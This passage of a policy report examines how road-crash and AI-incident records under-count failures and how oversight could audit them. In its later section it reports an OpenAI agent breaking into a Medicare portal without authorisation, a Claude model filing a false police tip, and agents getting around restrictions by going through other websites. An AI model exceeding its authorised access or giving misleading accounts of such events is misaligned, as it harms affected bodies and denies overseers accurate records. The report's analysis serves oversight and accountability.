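| Scotland | Police had no record of 45% of road casualties admitted to hospital |
| Hong Kong | Police had recorded 58% to 60% of crashes needing hospital care, but only about a third for children and cyclists |
| Hyderabad | Police knew of 2.3% of non-fatal injuries treated without admission |

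These figures cover different injuries, so they can't be used to rank the police forces. But they suggest that any count of robotaxi or driver assistance crashes based on police reports will be too low, especially for cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A direct comparison between robotaxis and human drivers also makes the human drivers look safer than they are, because robotaxi operators must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while many crashes between human drivers are never officially recorded.

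Hospital records can't fill all the gaps either. A nurse has little reason to ask whether Autopilot was on, and near misses don't appear in the records because nobody is hurt.

### Where incident databases get their cases

Public databases of AI incidents combine failures of many kinds, so people often use them to say which harms are growing. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), their cases come from published news, so they reflect what journalists, courts and regulators have made visible.

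News editors prefer certain stories, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that incidents are more likely to enter these databases if they are novel or emotive, centre on a person or cause a measurable harm such as a death. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries.

AIID depends on people who send in articles, which editors then review. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so what a small group happens to read can affect the totals. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, while he was searching the press in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases it had missed. He found fake celebrity advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, some dating from 2023 and 2024. A chart of incidents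 by the date they were added would show a wave of such scams in 2026 that had happened earlier. The same batch included a stroke after sinus surgery in 2022, apparently one of the TruDi cases.

AIM is largely automated. It takes groups of news articles about the same event and uses a language model to identify which of them describe an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, it had 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as AIID. Part of the difference comes from double counting. AIM processes news in four-day windows, so it may list an event again when later articles appear. For example, a teenager's suicide can make the news when it happens, when the family sues, when a parent testifies and when the company settles.

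Mengesha and colleagues measured this effect for US cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three individual cases.

AIID can have the opposite problem, because one entry may cover thousands of events. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Two entries about broad patterns accounted for almost all of them. Neither the number of entries nor the number of conversations is a good count of people harmed.

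Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. More public interest in AI produces more articles, but reporters lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the loss of interest probably has the larger effect, so the number of articles could stay flat while failures increase.

Comparing AIID with AIM would not reveal how many incidents both had missed, because both rely on the news. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, dropped a planned capture-recapture estimate using two other global lists because the corpus already included both lists. A police log or a set of court files would be a better second list for AI incidents, provided that reporters hadn't already used it as a source.

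### Turning a count into a rate

Even a complete count of failures has to be divided by exposure, such as miles driven. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had 14 reported crashes between the service's launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, put their mileage at an estimated 800,000, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often.

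Chance alone can't easily explain that difference. With 14 crashes, a 95% range for the true rate runs from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. But the robotaxi and human figures may count different things. The 14 crashes include a car that backed into an object at 1 mile an hour, which a human driver may not have reported, and another that was stationary when it collided with a bus.

Jang's analysis found that between 12% and 36% of the federal reports on automated driving from 2021 to 2024 described a crash serious enough for police to record, depending on the definition used. If the same shares applied to Tesla, about two to five of its 14 crashes would count, or one per 160,000 to 400,000 miles, a range that includes Tesla's figure for human drivers. The definition of a crash could therefore account for the entire gap, although the shares come largely from other companies'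 crashes and can't be used to estimate Tesla's real rate.

Other differences are harder to quantify:

- The mileage is an extrapolation from about 700,000 paid miles through November. Robotaxis also drive without paying passengers, and leaving out those miles makes the crash rate look too high.
- Tesla had safety monitors in the cars, who may have prevented some crashes. The software alone could therefore be worse than the figures suggest.
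- The robotaxis drove in one city, while an average for American drivers includes long stretches of highway, where crashes per mile are usually less frequent.

In July 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That result depends on what Tesla considers notable. Even if the definition is fair, zero incidents in 380,000 miles can only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about one per 127,000 miles. By November, Tesla's new Cybercab had been in eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven.

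A change in where people use a system can also change its crash rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead newsletter, 2026) argues that crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance have grown faster than the miles driven. It also notes that the share of those miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If off-highway miles are three times as risky as highway miles, this shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same.

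### A fairer comparison

Lin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to match the outcome, exposure, driving conditions, data collection method and benchmark group. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of Waymo comes much closer to this than the Austin figures do. It counted only crashes serious enough to report to police, and compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas and years. Over roughly 50 million miles, the Waymos had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

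The human rate in that study works out to one crash per 246,000 miles. Gioino also cites a national figure of one per 500,000 miles, which makes human drivers look about twice as safe. The definitions may differ, but much of the gap could come from comparing city streets with the whole country.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are chosen. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA adviser, told The Frisc that driverless cars in California crashed about as often as ride-share drivers, who crash six times as often as ordinary drivers. Her data included Cruise and Zoox and ended in November 2023, before most of Waymo's growth, so her finding doesn't contradict the insurance institute's result for Waymo.

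Comparisons of injuries need another adjustment because some robotaxis are empty when they crash. In Jang's sample of more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of the crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. About half of the driverless cars were empty. The injury share was 44% for those with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the driverless cars' apparent advantage. Counting tows is also misleading, because operators tow robotaxis that can't resume driving on their own, even when the damage is minor.

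Jang also used a method that doesn't require mileage data. Every ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. The automated vehicles hit the car in front only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. This is good evidence that they seldom run into the car ahead, provided that their own braking doesn't cause other drivers to hit them. Jang found no sign in the data that it does, but the method can't show how often the automated vehicles crash overall.

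Chatbots have no equivalent of mileage that outsiders can measure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while their share of conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who looked only at incident reports would have seen the increase and missed the falling rate.

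Both halves of that estimate depend heavily on OpenAI's own figures for how many users show signs of suicidal intent and how often its models respond well. The researchers applied those figures to other companies' chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users was falling and Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini. When they allowed for the uncertainty, their model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen.

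## What oversight could rest on these records

A regulator can use outside records to check a company's own reports even if those records cover only a few incidents. Suppose a robotaxi company must report every time one of its cars blocks an emergency vehicle, and it leaves out a share *q* of these incidents. An auditor picks *k* incidents at random from dispatch logs and looks for each one in the company's reports. The chance of finding at least one omission is

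1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If the company omits one incident in 20, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one omission in a sample of 60 incidents. At three hours per incident, checking the sample would take 180 hours of staff time. An audit after publication would also avoid the delay that NHTSA objects to.

The formula assumes that a company is equally likely to omit an incident whether or not it appears in the dispatch logs. But a company that knows a fire crew complained will probably report that incident, and may leave out one that nobody saw. The auditor should therefore choose the sample after the company has filed, and include records the company is unlikely to have seen. An omission would not prove concealment, since companies sometimes fail to find their own data.

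### More reports from robotaxi companies

In June 2026 Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, fleet sizes, road types and operating conditions. According to the Office of Senator Markey, they also wanted the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They had Tesla in mind, because it had used two comparisons that make its software look safer. It compared crashes in which its own cars' air bags deployed with federal figures for crashes that ended in a tow, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It also compared its cars with all US vehicles, which are older on average.

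Reporting mileage would cost companies little because they already count it, and NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required Cruise to report it. The main objection is that monthly mileage by city would show rivals how fast a company is expanding. NHTSA could reduce that harm by waiting a few months to publish the figures. It would also have to tell companies in advance not to expect confidentiality, as it does for most of the crash form. Otherwise, they could try to keep the figures confidential under *Argus Leader*.

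The senators also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, including blocked emergency vehicles, sudden stops, traffic violations and incidents involving school buses. They mentioned near misses as a gap in the data but did not request them as a separate category. Near misses are hard to define. If the term means passing within half a metre of a pedestrian, a company whose cars measure distance better will report more of them. Blocked ambulances and traffic tickets are a better place to start, because a dispatcher or police officer often has a separate record that an auditor can compare with the company's report.

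NHTSA describes its order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare companies. Lin and colleagues also warn against treating compliance data as an evaluation, and adding mileage would not be enough to make it one. But companies already use safety statistics to promote their cars, so the public needs some way to check those statistics.

California has gone further than NHTSA. Its old rules required companies to report crashes during testing within ten days and to report "disengagements", when a human driver takes over, once a year. A draft of the broader rules the state later adopted also gave companies 72 hours to report traffic tickets, according to The Frisc. Since July 1, 2026, a separate state law has required driverless cars to let police officers talk to a remote operator.

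Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the draft contained "no thresholds or standards for performance". The DMV can restrict or revoke a permit, but the draft set no failure rate that would require it to do so. A threshold would make the reports more useful but give companies a stronger reason to leave incidents out, so California would also need audits.

### Forms with a field for automation

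A standard field for automated driving on police crash forms would make it easier to find crashes like Jenifer Hanki's, which San Francisco's injury database did not link to a robotaxi. A federal guideline for these forms has included such fields since 2017, but states don't have to follow it.

A box marked "yes" or "no" would preserve the errors that police reports already contain. The form should also record how the officer knows, for example from the driver, the car's markings or its data recorder. A researcher could then set aside the cases that rest only on a driver's word until someone checks the car's data. The officer also needs an "unknown" option, so that nobody reads a blank as a "no".

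Dispatchers only need a category like the one San Francisco already uses. In hospitals, where staff may not know that an algorithm was involved, the software could add its name and version to the patient's record each time it produces a result. A doctor who later found a missed tumour could see which program had analysed the scan.

The main drawback of extra fields is that officers would have to spend time filling them in for thousands of crashes that have nothing to do with automation. Many officers would probably skip them, so it is better to have the software fill them in automatically wherever it can.

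### Logs, old versions and vendors' files

These forms can point an investigator to a system, but by then the company may have deleted its logs. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the providers and organisations using the systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would often be too short for a lawsuit. In *Benavides*, for example, the plaintiffs first asked Tesla for its crash data four years after the crash.

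Keeping all records for years puts users' privacy at risk, especially with chatbots, as the dispute over OpenAI's logs showed. A better rule would set a short general retention period but require a company to preserve the relevant logs once it learns of a serious incident or receives written notice from the person affected. American courts already expect companies to preserve evidence when they anticipate a lawsuit, but a company may not anticipate one until long after the harm.

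Investigators also need the version of the model that was running at the time. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping it runnable costs more, because the company would also have to keep the model's instructions, settings and connected tools. Many models give different answers to the same question, so a rerun can show what a model tends to do, but investigators need the log to see what it told a particular person.

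A government that buys an AI system can secure much of its access to records through the contract. Florida requires contractors acting on behalf of a public agency to keep the public records needed for their service and to provide them on request. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf. Neither rule clearly covers the design of a product that a vendor sells to many customers, so the contract should name the documents the agency will receive, such as test results, error reports and a list of software updates.

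Vendors may charge more for such terms or refuse them, and a small county has little bargaining power. A state could write one standard contract for all its counties. The agency could still withhold genuine trade secrets, but it would have the documents, and a court could review its refusal to release them.

### Two AI agents and the records they left

These reforms work best for cars, medical software and benefit systems, where someone usually knows which product was in use. But AI agents, which carry out tasks on the internet on their own, can affect an organisation that has never bought or installed them.

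Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response using almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company did not email Services Australia until September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

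Services Australia probably had traces of the intrusion, since OpenAI said its model had created a small test file on the server. But the timeline shows no response before OpenAI's email. Even if staff had found the file, they might not have known that an AI agent had made it, let alone whose agent it was. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that procedures built for malicious cyber activity were not designed to identify such a novel incident.

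On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

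The police site had the whole tip, but a false tip from an AI model can look just like one from a person. Before October 7, a records request for AI-generated tips would probably have found nothing.

Outside researchers found other agents without waiting for a developer to announce them. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and fairly strong evidence of agent activity from March 6, two months earlier than previously reported. The scans included attempts to break into the Australian health institute's website on June 20 and 21, but the researchers did not report any attack on the Medicare portal.

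They linked the attempts on the institute to OpenAI because the targets, methods and timing matched activity the company had already confirmed as its own, so the attribution relied partly on the company's own account. They also warned that the public records were incomplete, so they could not rule out successful attacks elsewhere.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described a failed attempt to hack a US Education Department site. Agents had sent the site more than 200,000 requests on June 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The methods resembled OpenAI's earlier activity, but the researchers would not confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

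| Affected body | Trace the agent left | Who told the affected body | Days from the event to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | A test file and requests to its server | OpenAI | 83 |
| Philadelphia police | A false tip, marked as spam | Anthropic | 81 |
| US Education Department | More than 200,000 requests | Outside researchers | 100 |

Developers could make their agents send a verifiable label naming the company and the model with every request. This would probably have identified the Philadelphia tip in July, if the site had stored the label. The label would be less reliable against an agent that gets around restrictions by going through other websites, as many in the scanning records did. Companies may object that websites would use the label to block their agents.

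### What the new incident laws make public

Several new laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to governments. They differ in how much the public can learn.

| Law | What companies must report | Who receives it, and when | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Certain incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Exempt from the state's records law; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
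| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents involving the most advanced models | The state, within 72 hours | Depends on the act's own limits and the state's records law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | National authorities, usually within 15 days | Depends on national access laws and the Act's confidentiality rules |
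| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible fixes | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | EU access rules, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations |

New York's general records law lets agencies withhold a company's information if disclosure would substantially injure its competitive position. This test is harder to meet than the federal one after *Argus Leader*, but that helps a requester only if the RAISE Act does not separately exempt the reports.

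The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company whose agent reached a live website during training could dispute whether that counts as real-world testing.

The Medicare and Philadelphia incidents would probably not have triggered a report under SB 53. Nobody was injured, and nothing made public suggests that either model deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The law was written for catastrophic risks, so it leaves out such incidents by design, but they are the kind that public bodies have had to deal with.

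Even when SB 53 applies, outsiders won't be able to match an anonymised summary to a police file or a server log. They couldn't run the audit described above, because it needs individual reports. Australia may do better, but it has not yet created a duty to report. The headline of the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstates the review, which recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but they set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

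There are good reasons to keep some reports confidential. A published report could reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it, and companies may be less candid if every near miss is made public. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others and publishes them without names. That model suits near misses that affected nobody outside the company, but it is harder to justify when an agent has broken into someone else's system.

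The most useful addition would be a duty for developers to tell the affected body promptly about a failure, as data breach laws already require in many places. This would add little work, since the developer has to investigate anyway. It would also create a record that the developer doesn't control. The Australian public learned about the delays largely because a government agency had received OpenAI's email and parliament could demand the correspondence. If the affected body is a private company, no records law would cover its copy of the notice, so a regulator should receive one too.

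### What only people inside the company can find

For many agent incidents, developers' self-reports are still the only realistic source. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which no outsider could have done. An agent that considers breaking into a website and then stops leaves no trace there, and when a model misbehaves on its developer's own computers, there is no affected body to notify.

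The weakness of self-reports is that the company chooses when to make them and how to describe the event. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability" that its model had "identified", which reads like a tip from a security researcher. By September 28, after the breach had become public, OpenAI was more direct, apologising in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledging that its models' access was unauthorised and that it should have responded better. In November the Australian government wrote of "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" its websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

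Outside assessors who work inside a company can check some of what it chooses not to report. US bank supervisors similarly station examiners in the largest banks. An assessor with access to an AI developer's logs could look for near misses and compare the company's draft report with the original record before the report goes to a regulator.

Reading a random sample of logs will probably miss rare failures. If an agent attacks an outside system once in a million runs, an assessor would have to check about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In practice, the assessor would depend on the company's search software. A good way to test that software is to plant known violations in the logs. If it misses one violation in 20, planting 60 gives a 95% chance that it will miss at least one.

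Assessors are expensive, and they may come to see problems as the company does. They are also less useful to the public if the company pays them, limits what they can examine or can cut their findings. Their notes would not automatically become public records. Records law generally doesn't cover private assessors, and FOIA has a separate exemption for bank examination reports, so even a government assessor could work largely in secret.

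Outside records therefore remain useful even where assessors have good access. If a police department or website operator discovers an incident that neither the company nor its assessor reported, the regulator has reason to check how the company and the assessor search the logs.
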